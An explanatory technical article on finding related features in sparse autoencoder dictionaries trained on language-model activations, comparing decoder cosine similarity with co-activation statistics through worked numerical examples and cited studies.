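# Finding related features in a sparse autoencoder dictionary by decoder similarity and co-activation

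## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and two ways its features can be related

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a feature (or a "latent" in many papers), and researchers usually describe it by what it fires on, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The full set of directions in one SAE is its dictionary, and the largest dictionaries hold millions. Many features are related. Two features may be parts of one broader concept, a general feature and a narrower version of it, or near copies of each other. Researchers look for these relations mainly by measuring the angle between two features' directions and collecting statistics on how the features fire together.

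### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for every token, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that later layers operate on. Each number usually doesn't track a single recognisable property of the text, which makes the model harder to interpret. For example, in the one-layer language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single neuron (one entry in the vector) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

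The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than the vector has entries by giving each property a direction in the space instead of an entry of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can work. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Almost perpendicular directions can overlap slightly, which causes interference. When one property is present, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it too. If the properties are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, those with overlapping directions seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can reduce the small interference to zero.

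*Toy Models of Superposition* describes toy networks trained to pass five artificial properties through two dimensions. When the properties were dense, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

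*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition as representing properties along overlapping directions from which some decoder can still recover each property. The survey uses this definition because neurons with mixed responses can also arise without superposition, when perpendicular directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. When two sparse properties share a single dimension, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. An SAE has a nonlinearity of this kind in its encoder.

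### The autoencoder and its loss

The SAE starts from activation vectors alone, without labels, and has to find both the directions and the amount of each direction in a given vector. For an activation vector $x$ it produces the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is a number, zero or positive, that gives how much of $d_i$ to add. The encoder computes that number:

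$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

where $e_i$ and $c_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The feature fires when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Note that $e_i$ and $d_i$ are separate vectors. Some training recipes start them off equal, but nothing keeps them so, and the condition under which a feature fires can drift away from the direction that it adds.

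Training adjusts all of these quantities to lower a loss, averaged over a very large sample of activation vectors (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues):

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, which grows with total activation and so pushes most features to zero on any one token. The researcher picks $\lambda$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a higher value gives sparser firing but worse reconstruction, and a lower value does the reverse. The formula assumes that every $d_i$ has length 1. Without a constraint like this, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening its directions and shrinking its activations to match.

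The L1 penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those that the reconstruction needs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaces the penalty with a TopK rule. On each token, the encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. The loss is just the reconstruction error. At equal sparsity, these SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs.

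Researchers also choose the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported three dictionaries trained on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features fired on the average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves some 12 million live features, or about 72 trillion pairs, which is too many for anyone to find the related ones by reading descriptions.

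### Features and underlying features

A feature, in the sense used so far, is a part of the SAE. Much of the later argument about related features depends on whether it can also be treated as a part of the language model. An underlying feature is a property that the model itself represents. The two need separate names because an SAE feature might capture an underlying feature, capture only a piece of one, or blend several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) make the same distinction, but use "latent" only for the learned unit and "feature" only for the property.

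Underlying features have no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include mixtures such as cat-plus-car. Counting only properties that people can understand would exclude those nobody has thought of yet. They finally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

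A low loss does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation vector, but it would reveal no structure. Good scores on interpretability tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

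Dictionaries also lack features for some things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still represent a borough that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can together identify a specific thing. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

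A subtler problem is that the sparsity penalty can lead a dictionary to learn combinations of the network's features instead of the features themselves. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one per combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" feature. If the six underlying directions are perpendicular with length 1, and both properties are present at strength 1, the separate features add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the L1 penalty. The combined feature has the direction $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ and gives the same reconstruction, but adds only its activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The loss is therefore lower with nine features, although the network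 has six underlying ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports signs of this in real dictionaries. A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, split a feature for Einstein into parts that matched "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that training a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a less specific version of that set. They were agnostic about whether a model is in any fundamental sense made of features. Leask and colleagues doubt that larger dictionaries approach such a set, because they gain more combinations of features as well as new ones. This disagreement affects how to interpret a group of close features, which reflects a group of similar properties in the model if the conjecture is right, but may be a handful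 of combinations with a shared component if combinations are common.

### A direction and a firing record

Each feature has a decoder direction $d_i$, which is fixed once training ends, and a list of activations $f_i(x)$ over the tokens of some body of text. The activations are mostly zeros and depend on the text. Features can be related through their directions, their activations, or both.

In the nine-feature dictionary, "blue square" and "blue circle" share one of their two ingredients, so the cosine of the angle between their directions is 1/2, where perpendicular directions give 0 and identical ones give 1. But they never fire together on inputs with a single object, so someone who looked only at joint firing would miss that both involve blue. Conversely, a feature for the topic of a passage and a feature for the grammatical role of the current word could repeatedly fire on the same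 tokens, with no reason for their directions to be close.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation don't constrain each other. An SAE can reconstruct its input exactly with two features that have identical directions but never fire together, or with two that have perpendicular directions but always fire in proportion. For example, a single feature for Arabic text could be split into two that keep its direction, one firing in the first half of each sentence and the other in the second. If the encoder can separate the two kinds of token, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same, because exactly one of the two features fires on each Arabic token, as strongly as the original did.

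The records do meet in one place. Suvorikova and colleagues write the average squared size of everything that the features add as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. For each pair, the amount of joint firing multiplies the overlap between the directions. If two features never fire on the same token their term is zero at any angle, and the reconstruction error gives no direct reason for their directions to be near or far apart. If they fire together often, an overlap means that each adds some of what the other also adds.

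### From near-perpendicular directions to neighbourhoods

Early theory gave little reason to expect many similar directions. Most of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 had independent properties, whose directions spread out as far as the space allowed. When properties always occurred together, training tended to place their directions at right angles. With two sets of ten co-occurring properties in ten dimensions, for example, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. The members of a co-occurring pair lay side by side only when space ran short, as with three pairs in two dimensions, and with still less capacity they collapsed into one direction. Properties that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

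In the first large dictionaries, however, features came in clusters. Bricken and colleagues found several features for Arabic script and several for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), with small angles between the features in each cluster. Templeton and colleagues found similar neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet, where features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

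Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the discrepancy comes from features' effects on the model's output, which had no counterpart in the toy networks. Several features might fire on full stops in somewhat different contexts, but all of them would help to predict a space followed by a capital letter. Similar predictions plausibly require similar neuron activity, and therefore similar directions. This is a reasonable explanation, and it would mean that the closeness comes from the language model. However, the coloured shapes show that a sparsity penalty can also produce close directions from underlying features that are all perpendicular.

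Relations between features matter in practice because people often use a single feature to work with a concept. They watch the feature to detect the concept, raise it to steer the model, or set it to zero to remove the concept. Researchers hoped for such uses from the beginning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) already mentions targeted model editing. But a single feature can miss part of its concept, as the main Arabic-script feature in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues does. By most standards it is a good feature, with a correlation of 0.74 between its activity and an independent score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens. Yet in a random sample of text it did not fire on five instances of the prefix *al-*, roughly the English "the", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character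 into several tokens, the main feature fires only on the last of them, and yet another feature fires on the first. Setting the main feature to zero would leave those two in place. Some concepts may not even have a main feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the category that matters for the model's behaviour.

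## Measuring how close two decoder directions are

Someone who has found the main Arabic-script feature and wants the others can look for features that add nearly the same vector. Decoder similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, measures how nearly the same they are:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Computing it requires only the SAE's weights, without running text through the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that, for this reason, it does not measure whether two features are active on the same tokens.

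### From a decoder matrix to a list of neighbours

Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the $m$ decoder directions, each divided by its length. The $m \times m$ matrix $D^\top D$ then has $s_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Feature $i$'s nearest neighbours are the features with the ten or twenty largest values in row $i$, excluding the diagonal entry, which compares the feature with itself. The same calculation works between two dictionaries trained on the same vectors. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to find the most similar feature in a smaller dictionary for each feature in a larger one.

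Sorting pairs by cosine similarity from highest to lowest misses features that point in opposite directions. These can also be related, because a feature's activation is never negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both directions along one axis. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) therefore reports the cosine similarity with the largest absolute value for each feature.

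The table of pairwise similarities grows with the square of the number of features. At four bytes per entry, 16,384 features need about 1.1 gigabytes and 131,072 features need 69. The 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would need 4.6 million gigabytes. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which compares features in different layers, had about 100 gigabytes of raw similarity values and set those below 0.1 to zero. Another option is to multiply a few thousand decoder columns at a time and keep only each feature's top neighbours, so the full table is never stored. Twenty neighbours for each of 34 million features fit in under 6 gigabytes, although the number of multiplications stays the same.

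### What chance would give

Whether a cosine of 0.1 is negligible depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose we compare a fixed unit vector with a random one in $n$ dimensions. If we choose the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first, the cosine is the first entry of the random vector. That vector's $n$ squared entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/n$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 entries, which gives a standard deviation of 0.021, so a cosine of 0.1 is nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

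A nearest neighbour is the largest of many cosines, so its baseline is higher. In high dimensions the chance that a random cosine exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions, about $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ therefore exceed $t$, and setting this number to 1 gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, this is about 0.09, which is a slight overestimate. The closest pair in the dictionary would reach about 0.13, because there are far more pairs than features. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the limiting distributions of both typical angles and the smallest angle.

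Nearest-neighbour cosines in real dictionaries exceed this baseline. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports their average for SAEs each trained on all layers of a model at once, with 64 features per activation dimension. The chance values below come from the formula.

| Model | Entries per vector | Features | Nearest neighbour by chance | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
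| Pythia-70m | 512 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 49,152 | 0.17 | 0.258 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 131,072 | 0.11 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 147,456 | 0.10 | 0.249 |

The Pythia-70m dictionary has the highest average cosine between neighbours, but that average exceeds its chance value by the smallest factor. In the Gemma dictionary, the average is about two and a half times the chance value. The cosines also vary widely around the average (the standard deviation is 0.105 for Gemma), so some features have much closer neighbours than others.

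The same paper compared the cosines of all pairs of directions in the Pythia dictionaries with those of pairs from an equal number of random vectors. The distribution for the trained directions sat slightly to the right and had slightly more high values. The paper also imitated an SAE that learns every feature again for each layer, by making one noisy copy per layer of a smaller random set. This produced a second peak near 0.5, and the trained dictionaries had far fewer close pairs than this imitation. So most pairs in these dictionaries are about as far apart as random vectors, and a minority are close.

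A low cosine is weak evidence that the model represents two properties separately, because the decoder directions were random when training started and may not have moved far. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training run in which the loss levelled off early, with the decoder directions still near their starting values. A high cosine is stronger evidence that two directions are related, because the probability that a random vector lies within a given angle (below 90°) of another falls exponentially with the dimension.

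### When all directions share a component

A high cosine can still have an uninteresting cause. Suppose that every decoder direction contains the same component, with a projection of 0.3 on one common axis $a$:

$$d_i = 0.3\,a + \sqrt{0.91}\,u_i$$

where the $u_i$ are random unit vectors perpendicular to $a$. Then $d_i \cdot d_j = 0.09 + 0.91\,(u_i \cdot u_j)$. The last term averages zero, so the expected cosine is 0.09. In 2,304 dimensions, an average pair would now be as close as nearest neighbours among 16,384 random directions, although the two features share nothing that the rest of the dictionary lacks.

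If every feature has the same projection, all cosines shift by the same amount and the order of neighbours stays the same. Unequal projections can change that order, because projections $p_i$ and $p_j$ add $p_i p_j$ to the cosine between two features. A feature with a projection of 0.6 gains 0.18 in cosine with each ordinary feature, whose projection is 0.3, and 0.36 with another feature whose projection is 0.6. It would therefore appear in neighbour lists throughout the dictionary.

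In the SAEs examined in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), decoder directions mostly don't point along the average activation vector, the obvious candidate for a shared axis. Their median angle to it is between 90° and 94°, depending on the family of SAEs, which would add at most about 0.005 to a typical pair's cosine. The activation vectors themselves are concentrated around their mean direction. Typically, 95% of them fit within 1–33% of the sphere's surface, whereas evenly spread vectors would need 95% of it. The decoder directions differ plausibly because the constant vector $b$ in the reconstruction supplies the mean, so the features don't have to.

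An easy way to detect a shared component along some other axis is to average all the normalised decoder directions and measure the length of the result. The square of this length is the average cosine over all pairs (counting each feature's cosine with itself, which hardly matters in a large dictionary). In the example above, the length is about 0.3, whereas 16,384 unrelated random directions would give about 0.008.

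**Centring** subtracts this average direction from every direction and rescales the results to length 1. In the example, it removes $0.3\,a$ and brings the average cosine back to about zero. If the projections vary, centring leaves part of the shared component behind, and removing each direction's whole projection onto $a$ works better. Both corrections affect only one axis, but that axis may carry meaning. In a dictionary with very many features for computer code, the average leans towards whatever those features share, so centring makes them look less alike than they are.

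**Whitening** corrects for a broader problem, which is that activation vectors vary far more along some axes than along others. It rescales the space until the variance is equal in every direction, and only then takes the cosine. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, the whitened cosine is

$$\frac{d_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_j}{\sqrt{(d_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_i)(d_j^\top \Sigma^{-1} d_j)}}$$

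This is the ordinary cosine after multiplying both directions by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the formula to compare two directions inside a language model (not SAE features). It estimates $\Sigma$ from 600 activation vectors and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry. Without such an addition, the estimated covariance has no inverse when there are fewer vectors than dimensions.

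Whitening can substantially change the cosine between two directions. For example, (0.9, 0.436) and (0.9, −0.436) have a cosine of 0.62. If activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, whitening divides the first entries by 3, and the cosine becomes −0.36. The cosine was positive only because both directions point the same way along the first axis, where activations vary most. Whitening changes nearly every angle and can reorder a feature's nearest neighbours. It also magnifies axes along which activations hardly vary, and these may be mostly noise.

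Some researchers whiten the activations before training instead. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) subtracts the mean activation, rotates the vectors onto their principal components, scales each component to a variance of 1, and trains the SAE on the result. Plain cosines between that SAE's decoder columns are already whitened cosines, so they aren't comparable with plain cosines from an SAE trained on unwhitened activations.

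None of these versions is the true angle. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as one choice of metric among others. Suvorikova and colleagues consider another, comparing the two directions after passing them through a linear approximation of the model's remaining layers. Two perpendicular directions can come out identical, so that adding either one changes the output in the same way. The plain cosine is the right measure of overlap in what two features add to the reconstruction. The whitened cosine is more useful for checking whether that overlap comes only from the few axes that dominate the activations.

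### Why decoders rather than encoders

Each feature also has an encoder vector $e_i$, and the same calculation would work on those vectors. Zhang and Wang argue for comparing decoders when looking for duplicate features. The encoder sets a boundary in activation space that determines when the feature fires, while the decoder holds the content the feature adds. Since activations cluster around a mean direction, a feature whose encoder is within, say, 40° of that direction would fire on nearly everything. Sparsity therefore pushes encoders towards a right angle with the mean, so, they argue, encoder directions cannot reliably follow meaning. Sparsity also removes duplicate encoders. Two features with the same encoder always fire together, so the SAE can merge them into one with the direction $d_i + d_j$ and reduce its sparsity penalty. Sparsity does not remove duplicate decoders this way if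 the features fire on different tokens.

The evidence for the claim about right angles is weak. Encoders have median angles of 88–93° to the mean, as the argument predicts, but decoders have median angles of 90–94°, and random vectors in 2,304 dimensions would typically be within about a degree of 90°. An encoder perpendicular to one axis can also still align with meaning in all the other dimensions. And the encoder has an offset $c_i$, which can keep a feature inactive on most tokens even if its encoder vector points partly towards the mean.

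Encoders are also related to content. Zhang and Wang themselves found median angles of 24–50° between a feature's encoder and its own decoder, or cosines of about 0.91 to 0.64. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. Cosines are well below the Gemma values throughout Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope features to those of its own SAE twice, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but for a smaller group the two methods picked different matches.

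The merging argument is sound for features with different decoders but fails for exact copies. Under the L1 penalty, two features with the same encoder and activation $f$ incur a total penalty of $2f$. The merged feature, with its decoder rescaled to length 1, incurs $f\|d_i + d_j\| = f\sqrt{2 + 2s_{ij}}$. If the decoders are perpendicular, merging reduces the penalty by 29%. At a cosine of 0.7 it reduces it by 8%, and at 1 it doesn't reduce it at all. (Under a TopK rule, merging always frees one of the $k$ places.) This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that, in an average SAE, sparsity hasn't eliminated pairs like these: 29.9% of the sampled pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 fire on almost the same tokens.

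Decoder directions are a better choice than encoder directions for finding related features. Leask and colleagues chose decoder similarity because it captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction and takes less compute than comparing activations. They also found that, above a cosine of 0.5, it agreed well with activation similarity between two small GPT-2 dictionaries ($R^2 = 0.87$). A search by encoder would miss many features that write similar vectors. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, Zhang and Wang measured an average encoder similarity of only 0.428 in the quarter of features that account for the largest share of activation, and 0.661 in the other three quarters. Records of feature activations show when features fire more directly than encoder vectors do.

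Decoder similarity does not show how often a feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction while the matching encoder almost never ranks in the top $k$. Such a feature appears in neighbour lists but contributes almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to remove features that never fire before counting close pairs. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang tested, this step removed an average of 0.08% of the pairs with similarity above 0.7 for the Gated training design and 52% for JumpReLU.

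### What a threshold does

A neighbour list returns a nearest neighbour even for a feature unrelated to any other. To decide which pairs are close, researchers set a threshold on decoder cosine similarity, often 0.7. Zhang and Wang count pairs at or above 0.7 as redundant. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) treats features from two dictionaries as shared if their decoder cosine similarity is above 0.7 and the correlation between their activations is at least 0.7.

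A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46° and means that about half of each direction's squared length lies along the other. In 2,304 dimensions, a threshold of 0.2 would already exclude practically all chance pairs among 16,384 features, so raising it to 0.7 mostly excludes weaker but real resemblances. In the coloured-shapes example, the 0.7 threshold narrowly accepts "blue" and its special case "blue square", which have a cosine of 0.71, but rejects "blue square" and "blue circle", two special cases of "blue" with a cosine of 0.5. Two directions can also be perpendicular even if each has a cosine of 0.7 with the same third direction.

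The same cosine threshold can select very different sets of feature pairs in different dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared features that detect words beginning with particular letters, such as "ab" or "ac", in two dictionaries. The median cosine among 22 such features was 0.1438 in the dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.0084 in the one of 131,072. A threshold of 0.1 would keep more than half of the pairs in the first dictionary and fewer than half in the second, and 0.7 is far above both medians. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many active features per token, so dictionary size may not be the only cause of the difference.

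Other measurements also depend on the training settings. In the multi-layer SAEs, nearest neighbours became closer as the dictionary grew and further apart as more features were active per token. For SAEs that differ only in their random starting values, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the average cosine between matched features falls as the dictionary grows and as more features are active, and rises with longer training. A threshold that works for finding neighbours within one dictionary may therefore be wrong for matching features between two.

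A better starting point is to compare the dictionary's distribution of cosines, excluding dead features, with that of the same number of random vectors of the same dimension. Taking a fixed top percentage of pairs does not replace this comparison, because it returns the same number of pairs even if none are unusually close. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds also helps. Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of activation have more close partners than average at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

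## Measuring how often two features fire together

Decoder similarity comes from the SAE's weights, but co-activation has to come from text. A researcher runs documents through the model, records which features fire on each token, and counts. For two features $i$ and $j$, every token falls into one of four cells. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens, $i$ fires 200 times, $j$ fires 100 times, and both fire on the same token 80 times:

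| | $j$ fires | $j$ silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ fires | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| $i$ silent | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the two features were unrelated, we would expect them to fire together on about 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 tokens, but they fire together forty times as often.

### From counts to a score

Let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens where both features fire, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers where only $i$ or only $j$ fires, and $n_{00}$ the number where neither does. Feature $i$ fires on $n_i$ tokens in total and feature $j$ on $n_j$, out of $N$ tokens. The table below gives scores for the example, an independent pair with the same firing rates, and a pair with the same rates in which $j$ fires only when $i$ does.

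| Measure | Formula | Example | Independent | $j$ only with $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $n_{11}/(n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01})$ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| Dice | $2n_{11}/(n_i+n_j)$ | 0.53 | 0.013 | 0.67 |
| Overlap | $n_{11}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | $(n_{11}+n_{00})/N$ | 0.986 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$ | 0.56 | 0 | 0.70 |
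| Normalised mutual information | $I_{ij}/\sqrt{H_iH_j}$ | 0.38 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Cosine of activation strengths (all equal here) | $\mathbb{E}[f_if_j]/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}$ | 0.57 | 0.014 | 0.71 |

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tried the first five of these in *The Geometry of Concepts* when grouping the features of one SAE. Simple matching is nearly useless for sparse features because the 9,780 tokens on which neither feature fires dominate the score. It gives an unrelated pair 0.97 and a strongly related pair 0.986.

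Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does, so it ignores tokens on which neither fires. The Dice score is $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, so the two rank pairs identically but need different thresholds. The overlap coefficient divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which the rarer one fires. It is good at detecting when one feature is a special case of the other, but it gives high scores to pairs that include a very frequent feature. A feature that fires on half of all tokens has an expected overlap of 0.5 with any unrelated rarer feature.

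The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no records. It is zero for independent features whatever their rates, but it can reach 1 only when both features fire equally often. For sparse features, the maximum is roughly the square root of the ratio of the lower rate to the higher. In the last column of the table, $j$ never fires without $i$, and phi is still only 0.70. Levinson (2026) argues in *MetaSAEs* that because phi is zero for independent features at any rates, a change in how often features fire does not by itself change phi. This is true of the chance level but not of the maximum.

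Phi can be low between a common feature and a rare one even if the rare one fires only where the common one does. In one of Levinson's examples, two dictionaries were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. One has a general feature for "flash" as something sudden and brief, and the other has a feature for Adobe Flash, the web software. The two features have a phi of 0.173, which Levinson attributes to how rarely the software sense occurs. If the Adobe feature fired only where the general one does, a phi of 0.173 would mean that it fires about 3% as often.

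When two sparse features never fire together, their phi is only slightly below zero. For $i$ and $j$, it would be −0.014. Levinson computed phi over 35 million tokens for all of the roughly 209 million pairs in a dictionary of 20,480 features for GPT-2 large. About 76% were negative, but the median was only −0.0005, and even the most strongly associated pairs reached only about 0.13. The average feature in that dictionary fires on one token in 320, and two features that fire at that rate but never together have a phi of −0.003. A phi of 0.1 is exceptional in such a dictionary, although it would be weak by the usual standards for correlations.

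Normalised mutual information starts from how much knowing whether one feature fires reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I_{ij} = H_i + H_j - H_{ij}$$

Here $H_i$ and $H_j$ are the entropies of the two records (the uncertainty about each without knowing the other), and $H_{ij}$ is the entropy of the pair. Each entropy is $-\sum p\log p$, where $p$ is a share of tokens. The sum runs over firing and silence for a single record, and over the four cells of the table for the pair. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides $I_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{H_iH_j}$. The result is positive both for features that fire together more often than chance and for features that fire together less often than chance. This ambiguity matters little for sparse features, because two features that never fire together would score just 0.003 at the rates in the example.

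All these scores are symmetric, so they don't show whether one feature predicts the other better than the reverse. In the example, $i$ is active on 80% of the tokens where $j$ fires, but $j$ is active on only 40% of those where $i$ fires, as expected if $j$ is a narrower version of $i$. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* applies such one-way percentages to features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, calling them necessity and sufficiency. At a sufficiency of 0.999 or more, it found two features that each almost guarantee a third in the next layer, like the inputs of an OR gate. One fires on organisations with "Life" in their names, the other on terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life", and the later feature fires on "Life" in general.

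The last row of the table uses activation strengths, which is how Suvorikova and colleagues define activation similarity. This score can differ a great deal from those based on counts. If both features fire at strength 5 on the 80 tokens they share and at strength 1 elsewhere, the cosine rises from 0.57 to 0.97. If the strengths are swapped, it falls to 0.06. Weighting by strength helps if weak firings are mostly noise, but a few very strong tokens can also determine the score.

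Unlike a Pearson correlation, this cosine does not subtract the mean activations. For rare features the means are close to zero, so the difference is small (0.57 against 0.56 in the example). But two independent features that each fire on half of all tokens, at constant strength, would have a cosine of 0.5 and a correlation of zero. Subtracting the means or using phi is therefore better when a dictionary contains very frequent features.

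None of these measures requires storing every activation. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* would have had to store about 3 trillion activations, so it processed batches of 32 passages of 128 tokens each and added each batch's counts and sums to running totals. The count-based scores need only the number of tokens, how often each feature fires, and how often each pair fires together.

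### What counts as firing together

Many researchers count a feature as firing only when its activation exceeds a threshold above zero, to exclude weak activations. Li and colleagues required an activation above 1. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* set the threshold at 20% of each feature's maximum activation, because the maxima vary so widely that a fixed threshold could exclude every activation of one feature and hardly any of another's.

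A higher activation threshold changes the score as well as the counts. Suppose $j$ fires weakly on half of the 80 tokens it shares with $i$, and the threshold removes those firings. Then $j$ fires 60 times, 40 of them with $i$, so Jaccard falls from 0.36 to 0.18 and phi from 0.56 to 0.36. Raising the threshold first removes tokens on which several features are each weakly active.

Some SAEs have no fixed threshold for when a feature fires. The BatchTopK design, which Levinson used, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on a token depends on what else is in the batch. Levinson therefore used 5 million tokens to calibrate a threshold for each feature that reproduces its BatchTopK firing rate as closely as possible, and used those thresholds to count when features fired.

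The choice of window matters even more. Features for opening and closing brackets never fire on the same token, but they do fire in the same documents. If each fires in 50 of 1,000 blocks of text and they share 48 of those blocks, their phi is about 0.96 when counted by block but slightly negative when counted by token. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and treated two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses whole samples from the corpus. Counting by block or sample picks out features that share a subject or a type of document, whereas counting by token picks out features that respond to the same word or position.

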